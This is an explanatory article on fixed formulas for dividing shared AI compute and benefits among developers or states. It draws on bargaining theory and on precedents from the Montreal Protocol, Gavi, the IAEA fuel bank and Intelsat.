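# Fixed rules for dividing shared AI compute and benefits

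## What is shared and how it can be divided

A fixed rule for dividing AI compute or benefits is an agreement in which several parties, usually AI developers or states, decide in advance how they will share a resource and do not reopen the question. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Benefits are the money, services or technology those systems produce, and benefit sharing means giving parties other than the developer some access to them. The parties can bargain over each share, as firms do when they set up a joint venture, or they can adopt a formula that calculates each share from measured facts, such as the number of chips each party contributed. A formula is attractive because the parties argue only once. Treaties and public funds have used such formulas for decades, but their record in AI is short.

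### What there is to share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing profits. Anyone writing a rule also needs to distinguish between types of resources, because chips, hours on a common cluster and permits to use compute behave differently when divided.

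Chips are the most tangible thing a consortium can share. It can hand a member a thousand AI processors, and the member then decides what runs on them. But chips lose value over time. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on second-hand hardware, tracked resale prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the A100, launched in May 2020, had lost 84.2% of its launch price. The V100, two years older, had lost 99.4% and sold for $60. Such chips often still work, but they lose value because newer ones do the same job faster. Nvidia's GB200 runs a trained model four to five times as fast as the earlier H100, according to *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an article from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre.

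The decline is not steady, however. An H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, according to an investment analyst's figures that Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026. Yet H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, when the oldest H100s were in about their fourth year, and even A100s cost more to rent than in January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported these increases from figures published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Higher rents during a shortage are consistent with a long slide in resale prices, but they make it very hard to say today what a chip promised for 2029 will be worth.

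A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the world's total as that total grows, even where prices hold steady. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A party that held 1% of it and bought nothing more would hold about 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Emberson's figure, has since estimated that quarterly chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on. If the total grew at that slower pace, the same 1% would still fall to 0.16% in two years. So a promise of ten thousand chips and a promise of 1% of the total may provide the same amount of compute when they are signed but very different amounts soon afterwards.

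Users can share a common cluster (many chips that work together as one machine) by dividing its hours, while the owner keeps the hardware. An hour given to one user is unavailable to others, and unused hours are lost. *The Compute Coalition*, a study of data-centre economics for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated that a 100-megawatt facility with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If a dispute over access left the facility idle for a month, it would lose about that much in sales. Buyers also compete for the chips themselves. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that suppliers' capacity for 2026 was so oversubscribed that chips made for Chinese buyers would almost certainly displace chips for American ones.

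A permit is a right to use compute up to some ceiling, such as a stated number of operations a year, and includes no hardware. It has value only where an authority caps the total and can catch anyone who uses more than their permits allow. The authority can divide permits as finely as it likes at almost no cost, but a holder without chips can only sell a permit, if the scheme allows sales. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute suits this kind of control better than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Owners can also shut others out of a physical machine, and inspectors can measure computing power and verify reports of it.

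Access to models is attractive to share because models are easy to copy and one party's copy takes nothing from another's, but running a model takes chips. About half of the compute that OpenAI used in 2025 went to serving its products to users, and the rest went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A promise of model access for every member state is therefore partly a promise of chip-hours. The cost per use can be low. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a firm that sells data on compute prices, put it at $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) for running models that anyone can download on rented chips. That range assumes the chips are always busy, and idle time would raise the cost.

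Money is the easiest thing to divide. It can go to anyone in any amount, and a recipient who would rather have chips can buy them if somebody will sell. It is harder to agree on how much there is to divide. Princeton CITP noted that Barclays cut its forecasts of AI firms' 2025 earnings by up to 10% to allow for shorter chip lives. Parties to an agreement that promised a tenth of profits could therefore disagree about how many years a chip lasts.

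### Who holds the compute now

Five American companies own most of the AI compute that might be shared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share at roughly a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

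A rule based on "each party's compute" would have to specify whether that means compute owned, used or hosted. OpenAI owns very little hardware and rents from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using some 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, probably more than any other developer. Its share would therefore be near zero if a formula counted chips owned, but among the largest if it counted chips used. For states, the natural measure is the compute hosted in their territory. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%.

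Any count also needs a unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts all chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the result can mislead because two chips with the same peak rate may perform quite differently on a given task.

### Four ways to divide

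The market already divides much of the compute. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The hour goes to whoever pays, without any need to agree on who deserves it, and parties without money get nothing. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) calls this the passive route by which AI resources spread between countries and contrasts it with deliberate mechanisms for sharing.

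One deliberate method is to let an authority decide case by case. Google's management does this when it splits the company's chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its own products. Sastry and colleagues describe governments that also do this when they restrict chip sales to rivals and subsidise compute for users outside the big technology companies. Discretion lets the authority act quickly and use information that no formula would capture. The weakness for recipients is that a grant this year gives them no claim to one next year.

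Parties with no authority above them can negotiate quotas, which are shares for named parties, such as 40% for one state, 35% for another and 25% for a third. The parties can fit the numbers to their circumstances as closely as they like. But the numbers are specific to those parties at that moment, so when a fourth state wants to join, the other three have to bargain again.

An allocation rule sets how a resource is divided without naming the recipients. For example, it might grant each member cluster hours in proportion to the chips that member supplied. The rule often comes with an eligibility criterion, a stated test, such as a security audit, that a party must pass to use the resource at all. Parties make a pre-commitment when they bind themselves now to follow the rule in later decisions. They still have to bargain over the formula, and a strong party will press for one that suits it.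 A consortium could also assign half its hours by rule and sell the rest.

### Outside options and the Nash solution

Judging whether a rule improves on negotiation requires some idea of what negotiation would produce. That depends heavily on each party's outside option, which is what the party gets if it leaves the agreement or never joins.

Take an invented case. Two developers, A and B, can pool their chips and build a system worth 100. Alone, each would build something worth 20. Their outside options add up to 40, so cooperation creates a surplus of 60, and the bargaining is about that 60. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this type, now known as the Nash bargaining solution: choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. If A receives *x*, B receives 100 − *x*, and the product is

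(*x* − 20) × (80 − *x*).

The product of the two sides' gains is greatest at *x* = 50, where each side gains 30 and the product is 900. A split of 60 to 40 would give 40 × 20 = 800. Each developer therefore gets its own 20 plus half of the surplus, 50 in all.

Nash justified splitting the surplus equally by laying down four conditions and proving that only this solution meets them all. The first is that the parties leave no value unclaimed, and the second is that parties in identical positions receive identical payoffs. The third is that changing the units of either side's payoff does not change the outcome. The fourth is that removing possible agreements other than the chosen one does not change the choice.

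Splitting the surplus equally does not always split the whole equally. Suppose A could make 40 alone while B could still make only 20. The surplus falls to 40 and each side gets half of it, so A ends with 60 and B with 40. A gains 10 and B loses 10 because A's alternative has improved, even though A contributes nothing more to the joint project. For the same reason, a party whose alternatives improve after signing may press for renegotiation, the reopening of agreed shares.

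The two developers could instead adopt a rule that sets shares in proportion to the chips each supplies. If A supplies 70% of the chips, A gets 70 and B gets 30, whatever either could earn alone. Both get more than 20, so both have reason to join. If A supplies 85%, B gets only 15 and does better to stay out. With outside options of 20 each, the developers can adopt any rule that gives A between 20 and 80. If A's outside option rises to 40, the range narrows to between 40 and 80, and a rule that once satisfied both may no longer satisfy A. A formula can leave outside options out of the calculation of shares, but they still affect whether the parties stay.

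The example is simple partly because its payoffs are in money, which the parties can transfer to each other without loss. An hour on a compute cluster, by contrast, may be worth a lot to a developer with a model ready to train and little to one without, so equal hours can produce very unequal gains.

### The claim and its premises

The case for fixed rules is that parties who share compute or benefits do better to agree on a formula once, and live with what it yields, than to bargain over each party's share. It rests on four premises:

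1. The parties can make the criteria objective.
2. A rule costs less to agree than quotas do.
3. The rule will hold when circumstances or bargaining strength change.
4. The parties will accept the resulting division as fair.

None of these is obvious. OpenAI's position shows that even when a quantity is measurable, the parties may have to choose between two measurements that give opposite results. A formula may not reduce bargaining either, because parties who can work out what each candidate formula would give them may fight over the formula as they would have fought over quotas. It is more likely to reduce bargaining where they cannot foresee their own positions, or where one rule replaces many rounds of talks. It is also doubtful that a rule would last, because total compute has been growing two- or threefold a year and outside options can change considerably during an agreement. Fairness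 affects durability too, since a party that resents its share has a motive to reopen the agreement. Under the 70–30 rule, B gains 10 over what it would have alone while A gains 50, and B may think that reason enough to refuse.

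## Eligibility criteria in place of negotiated quotas

The case for fixed rules assumes that the parties can make their criteria objective. Any number looks objective once it is in a treaty, so the word needs a stricter meaning. A criterion counts as objective here if it passes four tests:

1. Someone can observe the fact it depends on.
2. Other parties can verify that fact without relying on the claimant's word.
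3. An official can apply the criterion without a political vote.
4. A party cannot cheaply manipulate the fact to get a better result.

Few criteria pass all four tests. The number of chips in a developer's data centre is easy to observe, and inspectors could verify it, but the developer might borrow chips for the week of the count. A developer's forecast of its compute needs is a worse criterion, because nobody else can check it and the developer loses nothing by inflating it. A requirement to "use AI responsibly" is hard to apply without a vote, since two honest officials could examine the same developer and disagree.

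A criterion can also be observable, verifiable and hard to fake but still be a bad one. A state's land area meets all three tests, but almost nobody would divide compute by it. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, needed an indicator to decide which countries to support. The first requirement that Gavi (2009) put to its board was that the indicator fit the alliance's objectives. The others included comparable measurement, regular updates and transparency.

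Criteria can determine who qualifies (a threshold), how much each party receives (a formula), and when it receives it (a trigger). For example, a compute pool might admit any state that hosts less than 1% of the world's AI compute, allot hours in proportion to population, and release them only when a commercial supplier cuts a state off. Under this rule, states near 1% would have a reason to stay just below it, every state would have a reason to overcount its population, and a state and its supplier may disagree about whether a cut-off has happened.

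### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3 kilograms

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its Article 5 lets some developing countries delay the original controls by ten years. The current text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, sets two conditions. The party must be a developing country, and its yearly consumption of the chemicals in Annex A (the CFCs and halons that the treaty controlled first) must have been below 0.3 kilograms per head on the day the treaty took effect for that country or at any later time before 1999.

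Consumption is calculated as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. Officials can work it out from factory and customs records without counting equipment such as refrigerators. A country of 50 million people could consume just under 15,000 weighted tonnes a year and still qualify.

A qualifying country also had to keep its consumption at or below the same 0.3 kilograms per head during the delay. Its later cuts were calculated from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower.

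The parties identified developing countries by name rather than by a numerical threshold. They drew up the list at their first meeting in May 1989, as Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) records. They later decided not to adopt criteria for future cases and to consider each application individually, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7*. The Secretariat also records that later meetings dealt with requests from Cyprus, Romania and Croatia to leave the list. The consumption test therefore applies only to countries that the parties have already accepted by name.

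Within that group, the treaty's secretariat classifies countries from the data they report, which is mostly clerical work. If a country's data are incomplete, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5* allows a temporary classification for two years, and for at most two more if the country has asked for help with its figures. The status then lapses, so a government cannot keep the extra time by withholding its data.

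The parties kept other decisions for themselves. A qualifying country may report that it cannot comply because promised finance and technology have not arrived. The next meeting of the parties then decides what to do, and until it does, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

The parties also negotiate a new formula for each new group of chemicals. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the earlier coolants, a developing country's baseline is its average consumption in 2020–22 plus 65% of its baseline for the previous generation of chemicals. It may consume 100% of that baseline through 2028, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 and 20% from 2045. The parties may allow a country to follow a later schedule with a baseline from 2024–26. Once the parties agree on a formula, they can use it to calculate the limit for every country on the schedule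 without negotiating each one's tonnage separately.

### Gavi's income threshold

Gavi, which has inspired a proposal for a compute alliance, bases eligibility on gross national income (GNI) per head. Its original threshold was $1,000. When the board considered raising it in 2009, members could see that 58 countries would qualify at $1,500 and 65 at $2,000, compared with 72 on the existing list. Gavi adopted $1,500 for 2011, with a yearly adjustment for inflation, according to the Center for Policy Impact in Global Health's *Gavi AID Transition Profile* (2019). The members knew which countries would qualify under each option, so they could still bargain over whom to include, but once the threshold was set, no country had to negotiate its own place.

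The choice of data matters as much as the threshold. For 2006–10, Gavi kept the $1,000 threshold but switched to 2003 income data. Kiribati became eligible as a result, and Gavi's support for China and Turkmenistan ended in the same period.

Gavi has little discretion when it updates each country's status every 1 January. Under its *Politique d'éligibilité et de transition* (2025), in force since January 2026, it uses income figures that the World Bank released the previous July. The status also determines what the country pays under Gavi's *Co-financing Policy* (2026). The poorest countries generally pay 20 cents a dose. Those above the World Bank's low-income line pay a fraction of each vaccine's price, and that fraction grows by 15% a year up to a limit of 80%.

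Gavi starts phasing out support only when a country's latest income and its three-year average both exceed Gavi's threshold and the country already pays at least 35% of its vaccine costs. The country then has eight years, or twelve if it is a small island state, before it must pay the full cost itself.

Officials step in where the figures are missing or misleading. If the World Bank classes a country as low-income but publishes no GNI figure for it, Gavi's chief executive may put it in the poorest group. If the World Bank does not classify the country, the board must decide. The chief executive can also waive a country's payments for up to three years when war or disaster cripples its government. The board has also approved special strategies for Nigeria and Papua New Guinea.

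In December 2024 the board also raised the threshold itself, to $2,300 for 2026, a third above the $1,730 that Immunization Economics' *Updated co-financing, eligibility and transition thresholds, and more from Gavi* gave for 2023. Inflation adjustments had kept the threshold constant in real terms, but Gavi's *Eligibility, Transition and Co-financing, including Catalytic Phase* (2024) argued that an income above it no longer showed that a country could pay, because vaccine bills had grown and some economies had stagnated. The board raised the threshold for every country instead of writing an exception for Angola. Angola and Timor-Leste, which had already left the programme, became eligible again, and the number of eligible countries rose to 56.

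### The IAEA fuel bank's trigger

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a reserve in Kazakhstan of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for nuclear power stations. Its board created the reserve on 3 December 2010 to give countries an alternative to producing their own fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010). The reserve can hold 90 tonnes, and no state has a share in it. A qualifying state pays the market price, and the agency uses the money to restock, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The criteria therefore mainly have to determine who may buy and when.

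A state may buy if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a power plant and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means. It must also have a safeguards agreement in force, which lets IAEA inspectors check that the state is not diverting nuclear material. The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed.

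Anyone can look up whether a safeguards agreement is in force, but it is much harder to establish why a supplier stopped delivering. Under a 2009 draft of the criteria, the Director General had to find that the disruption had no technical or commercial cause. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), doubted that anyone at the agency could do this, because the agency does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to judge whether either side has broken them. The present criterion refers to "exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer" and no longer requires a finding about commercial causes, though the Director General still has to decide what is exceptional.

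The board does not vote on requests, but it can affect them indirectly, because a state is ineligible while the board is considering safeguards issues about it. NTI, the foundation whose $50 million pledge helped start the bank, presents this rule as one reason the criteria are largely objective. Whether an issue is before the board is easy to check, but the board's 35 member states could stop a country from buying fuel by keeping a dispute about it on the agenda. NTI acknowledges that states the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the agency as neutral. Goldschmidt also objected that the draft criteria did not cover nuclear safety or security.

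A reserve of compute for states that lose access to their cloud provider would need a similar trigger. Logs could show that the service had stopped, but not whether the provider had cut it off on its government's orders or because the customer had failed to pay.

### Intelsat's move from quotas to metered use

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications system, began with negotiated quotas and later replaced them with a formula. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this change and recommends the consortium as a template for an international AI project. In 1964 the founders based each member's share of the votes on estimates of its international telephone traffic, and the United States started with 60.1%. Members that joined later could hold at most 17% combined, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally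 to make room.

Forethought puts the lowest possible US share under this arrangement at 50.5%. But 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The difference matters because a floor of 49.9% would not guarantee the US a majority. A starting share of 61% would give a floor of 50.6%.

The founders had agreed at the start to negotiate permanent terms later. Those talks opened in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971. The agreements in Intelsat (1971) entered into force on 12 February 1973. A paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives noted that they had no end date.

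Under Article 6 of the 1971 Operating Agreement, each member's investment share equals its percentage of all use of the satellites, apart from some exceptions in the same article. Intelsat measured use in money. For each member, the calculation takes the charges payable for satellite use in the six months before the shares are set and divides them by the number of days for which charges were payable:

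daily use = charges payable ÷ days for which they were payable

investment share = the member's daily use ÷ the sum of all members' daily use

If a member owes $1.8 million for 180 days, or $10,000 a day, and the daily figures of all members add up to $100,000, its share is 10%. A newcomer that owes $1.2 million for 120 days also averages $10,000 a day, so it gets the same share as that member. Nobody has to bargain over how many votes the newcomer deserves or who should give them up. Each member's share also determined how much of the organisation's assessed value belonged to it.

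Bargaining still shaped parts of the permanent agreement. The members capped the US vote at 40% regardless of use. They also kept a say in setting the charges, which gave them some control over how use was measured. If the charge for one kind of service rose, its heavy users would gain investment share even if they made no more calls than before.

### Just above a threshold

A threshold can treat nearly identical parties very differently. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that consumed 0.29 kilograms of CFCs and halons per head in 1997 could delay compliance by ten years. A developing country that consumed 0.31 kilograms could not, unless it got below 0.3 before 1999, so it had an incentive to cut its consumption slightly or to underreport it.

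Gavi phases out its vaccine support gradually, so crossing its income threshold matters less. Suppose a country pays 40% of the price of its vaccines in the first year after it crosses the threshold. If support simply stopped, a one-dollar rise in income per head could multiply its bill by two and a half. Under the phase-out, the country's share rises by 7.5 percentage points a year until it reaches 100% in the ninth year. If prices and doses stay the same, the first increase raises its bill by just under a fifth.

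Errors do less damage for the same reason. If statisticians slightly overestimate a country's income, it pays a few points more for a year or so. If the next figures put its income back below the threshold, it returns to the earlier phase. The three-year average partly protects against a single unusual year, and a country whose income has jumped by more than 30% in one of the last five years can get two extra years before the phase-out begins. A government also has less reason to understate its income when a year below the line is worth 7.5 points instead of 60.

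The parties to the Montreal Protocol reduced the effect of changes in status in a different way. If better data move a country into the group with extra time, it may use what remains of the ten years. If better data move a country out of that group, projects approved during its temporary status keep their funding.

A phase-out has drawbacks. Gavi's donors keep paying for countries with incomes above the threshold, and support still ends, only later. A compute pool that gave free hours to developers with fewer than 10,000 chips would, under the same approach, withdraw an eighth of the hours each year after a developer passed that number. The developer would then have no reason to avoid passing the threshold, but the pool would have to supply hours to some developers that could easily afford them.

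### Inflated use

When a formula rewards past use, parties may lie about how much they used. Audits help here because they put something at risk. Suppose a member of a compute pool can gain hours worth 10 by overstating its use, and loses hours worth 30 if auditors catch it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the lie pays on average only when

10 × (1 − *p*) > 30 × *p*,

which means when *p* is below 25%. The auditors can leave most claims unchecked as long as the penalty is large and they are able to impose it.

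The Montreal Protocol has a procedure for checking figures that affect a country's later limits. In 2025 Guinea asked to revise its HFC data for 2020–22, its baseline years. The treaty's implementation committee considered the request under a method the parties had already set, then sent it to the full meeting of the parties, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. The parties also removed one motive for convenient corrections by deciding that a country may correct its data for a past year but cannot change its classification for that year by doing so.

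Audits don't stop a country from raising its baseline through real but wasteful use. A country that bought extra CFCs in 1995–97 for this purpose would have had accurate customs records. The Montreal negotiators limited the possible gain by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per head. The HFC formula has no such cap, and its baseline years were still in the future when the parties adopted it in 2016. They could have avoided the problem by choosing past years, but a country whose industry was just starting to grow would then have had a very low limit.

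Intelsat's formula discouraged waste because a member could raise its share only by using more of the system and paying for it. Members earned returns on their investment, so some of that money would come back. If those returns followed investment shares, a member with 10% would recover at most 10 cents of each extra dollar, and one with 40% at most 40 cents. Padding its usage would therefore have cost a large member less than a small one, but it always cost something. In a compute pool that metered hours without charging for them, a member could raise its share by running pointless training jobs and still pass any audit of its logs.

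### Criteria written to fit one party

A criterion can be worded generally and still be designed to favour one party. Intelsat's 1964 traffic estimates counted domestic as well as international telephone calls, provided they covered more than 2,000 kilometres. Any country could in principle benefit, but Forethought notes that the rule raised the US share because calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted.

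A similar-looking clause in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let a party add the output of certain unfinished factories to its 1986 production, the baseline for its cuts. The factories had to be complete by 31 December 1990, and the extra output could not take the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head. The clause does not mention any country by name, but its conditions were probably chosen with particular factories in mind.

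Such a clause can pass all four tests of objectivity. Inspectors can see whether a factory is finished, and nobody needs to vote on whether a date has passed. Tailoring is easier to detect by changing the numbers slightly and seeing who is affected. If moving a date by a year or a distance by 500 kilometres would change the result for only one party, the drafters probably had that party in mind. It also helps to ask whether the reason for a criterion makes sense to someone who does not know who benefits. Gavi's concession for sudden jumps in income applies to few countries, but the reason is easy to guess, since the jump may not last.

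An important party may join only if the rules are tailored to it, and an agreement without that party might be worth much less. In that case, a named exception with an end date is usually better than general wording, which can be used in ways the drafters did not intend. At their first meeting, the Montreal parties had to clarify the clause on unfinished factories, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/12G* records their ruling that it did not permit extra production for export to countries outside the treaty.

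## What bargaining costs and whether a rule lowers the cost

Parties can agree that a criterion is objective and still argue for years about whether to adopt it. The case for fixed rules therefore also needs its second premise, that agreeing on a rule has a lower bargaining cost than agreeing on quotas. Bargaining cost is the value that parties lose through delay, failed talks, effort and concessions made to reach an agreement. Much of it arises because the parties hide what a deal is worth to them.

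### Hidden values

Suppose one member of a compute consortium holds a block of cluster hours that another member wants to buy. Each knows what the hours are worth to itself but not to the other, so the holder has a reason to exaggerate their value and the buyer has a reason to understate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under any bargaining procedure, some trades that would benefit both sides will fail if the ranges of possible values overlap, either side may walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

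Their worked example shows the size of the loss. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The best possible procedure transfers the hours only when the buyer values them at least 25 more than the holder does. The two sides can achieve this simply by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A holder who values the hours at 30 then does best to ask for 45, and a buyer who values them at 50 does best to offer about 42. They don't trade, although trading would have created a gain of 20. Over all possible values, missed trades like this one reduce the total gain by about 16% from what fully informed parties would have achieved.

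The consortium could instead fix the price at 50 before anyone knows who will want to trade. The hours would change hands whenever the holder valued them below 50 and the buyer above 50, and neither would gain by bluffing. But if the holder valued them at 20 and the buyer at 45, they would miss a worthwhile trade. Under the same assumptions, a fixed price loses 25% of the possible gains, more than the best negotiation loses. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

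A fixed price can also allow every worthwhile trade. In another of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so trade is worthwhile only when the values are 1 and 3, and both parties would then accept a price of 2. Fixed terms are therefore better suited to parties that fall into a few distinct types than to parties whose needs vary continuously. The theorem covers two parties and one indivisible object, so the 16% figure does not apply to a consortium that can divide its hours finely. The consortium's members would still have the same reasons to bluff.

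### Delay

Suppose a pool of compute is worth 100 when talks begin and loses 3% of its remaining value each month that the parties argue. This rate is realistic for chips: the fall in the A100's resale price between 2020 and 2026 averages about 2.6% a month. After six months the pool is worth

100 × 0.97⁶ = 83.3,

so the delay has cost 16.7%. A party that can have 42 now should take it even if it is certain to win half the pool in six months, because half of 83.3 is 41.7. If it has only an even chance of winning half and will otherwise have to settle for 42% of what remains, waiting is worth about 38. The loss is smaller if the parties can use their own chips during the talks, since they then forgo only the extra value of pooling.

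Both sides can do this calculation, so we might expect them to settle on the first day. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If the pie starts at 100 and shrinks by 3% a month, the first player offers 49.2 and keeps 50.8. The other player could refuse and make its own offer a month later, but it would then keep 50.8% of the remaining 97, which is also 49.2. It therefore accepts the first offer, and none of the pie is lost to delay.

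The cost of delay still affects who gets what. In a version where each player pays a fixed sum for every round, the player who makes the first offer gets the whole pie if its cost is even slightly lower than the other's. A developer with plenty of its own chips could similarly get better terms because it can wait.

The players agree immediately only because each knows how much the other loses from delay. If these losses are hidden, a party that loses little may have to prove it by waiting, and a party that loses more may also wait for a while to seem patient. Talks can also stall when the parties see only two acceptable deals and each waits for the other to give in, or when negotiators have publicly promised not to back down. Even well-informed parties may postpone dividing one cluster because a second will be ready soon and they want to trade concessions across both.

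Delay can make a fixed price better than negotiation. In the earlier example, the best negotiation captured 84% of the possible gains and the fixed price captured 75%. If negotiating takes four months and each month of delay reduces the gains by 3%, negotiation captures about 74%, slightly less than the fixed price.

### One number instead of many

Twenty parties that negotiate quotas have to settle 19 separate numbers, since the last share follows from the others. Voting may not settle them. Suppose three members divide 100 hours by majority vote, and A and B propose to take 50 each. C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer C 50 and keep 50. A can then offer B 60 and keep 40, which leaves C with nothing again. Each proposal beats the one before by two votes to one, so the cycle can continue.

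A vote on a single number can avoid this cycle. If each member has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median member's favourite beats every alternative. Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, used this as part of his case for negotiating a carbon price instead of national emissions quotas. *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (Weitzman 2014) compares a treaty that sets a separate quota for each of *n* countries with one that sets a single minimum price on emissions and lets each country collect and keep the revenue.

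His other argument is that bargaining over a common price gives each country a reason to want strict terms, because a higher price raises its own costs but also makes every other country cut emissions. A country that bargains over its own quota wants it to be as large as possible. In Weitzman's model, a majority vote weighted by population comes close to the most efficient price when the median benefit per head from cutting emissions is close to the average.

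Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) illustrate the effect with a game in *Global Carbon Pricing*. Ten selfish players have $10 each. A referee doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally, so each dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gave it. If the referee holds each player to their own pledge, nobody pledges anything. If the referee instead makes every player contribute the lowest amount anyone pledged, a player who pledges $10 risks nothing, because they pay the full amount only if all the others do. All ten then pledge $10, and each finishes with $20.

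A compute pool could use the same approach by requiring every member to contribute the same percentage of its chips. A member that voted for a higher percentage would give up more chips but also get more from everyone else. The approach works less well for dividing the pool. If the members gave population more weight in the formula, compute hours would move from members with many chips to members with many people, and neither group would have a reason to compromise.

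Weitzman saw the same problem with emissions quotas. In his chapter of the book by Cramton and colleagues, he considered a formula that would give each country a fixed fraction of a negotiated world total. Each country would have reasons to want a low total but would still want the largest possible fraction for itself. He expected talks over fractions to be as difficult as talks over quotas.

Climate negotiators never agreed on a formula for quotas. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* points out that if every country had made the same percentage cut from 1990 levels, the talks would have had only one or two numbers to settle. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries were supposed to cut emissions by an average of 5%, but commitments within the European Union ranged from a 30% cut to a 40% increase. This does not prove that a common price would have been easier to negotiate.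 Weitzman himself called that claim a plausible conjecture that he could not prove, and no global carbon price exists to test it.

### Transfers

A common parameter affects parties differently, and those that lose may demand compensation. Gollier and Tirole, who also contributed to the book by Cramton and colleagues, show how this can complicate a uniform price. They start with 100 identical countries. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does $1 of damage in every country, or $100 in total. Each country can eliminate 80% of its emissions for $50 a tonne and the rest for $200 a tonne. No country would spend $50 to avoid $1 of damage to itself, but all would vote for a common price of $100, which would make each of them cut the cheaper 80%.

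Now suppose only ten of the countries emit anything. The other 90 would vote for a price of $200, which would eliminate all emissions at no cost to themselves, and the ten emitters would probably leave the agreement unless the others paid them to stay. The negotiators would then have to settle a payment for each country as well as the price, so they would again have to agree on about as many numbers as with quotas. Weitzman replied that countries would argue less over such payments if each kept its own carbon revenue.

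A formula can also set the transfers. Gollier and Tirole discuss a rule that divides tradable emission permits partly by current emissions and partly by population. With chips in place of emissions, it becomes

share of the pool = *g* × share of chips + (1 − *g*) × share of population,

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that the parties negotiate. A member with 40% of the chips and 10% of the people gets 25% of the pool if *g* is 0.5. Each increase of 0.1 in *g* gives it another three percentage points.

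The parties now have only one number to settle, *g*, but it can still change this member's share by 30 points, and each party can calculate the value that suits it best. A formula like this therefore reduces the number of disputes but not necessarily the stakes. The formula may also ignore reasons for refusing to join. Gollier and Tirole thought that Canada and Russia might reject their permit formula because they had less to fear from warming than other rich countries.

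Separate concessions can work better when a few parties have special reasons to hold out. Gollier and Tirole cite the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. Midwestern states with high emissions delayed the agreement until they had secured enough free permits, but the long negotiations succeeded.

### Why longer deals may be harder to reach

A fixed rule also makes the first negotiation matter more because its terms will last longer. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that longer-lasting terms can make agreement harder. Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon agreed that this helps to enforce a deal, but added that states also bargain harder over terms they expect to last.

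In his model two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and they hold out until one of them gives in. After that they cooperate under the threat that cheating will end the agreement. In the equilibria where they do not settle at once, the expected wait is

*s* ÷ (*r* × *w*),

where *s* is how much more a state gets each year from its favourite deal than from the other one, *r* is the annual rate at which the states discount the future, and *w* is what they would gain in total each year if each got its less favoured deal instead of no deal.

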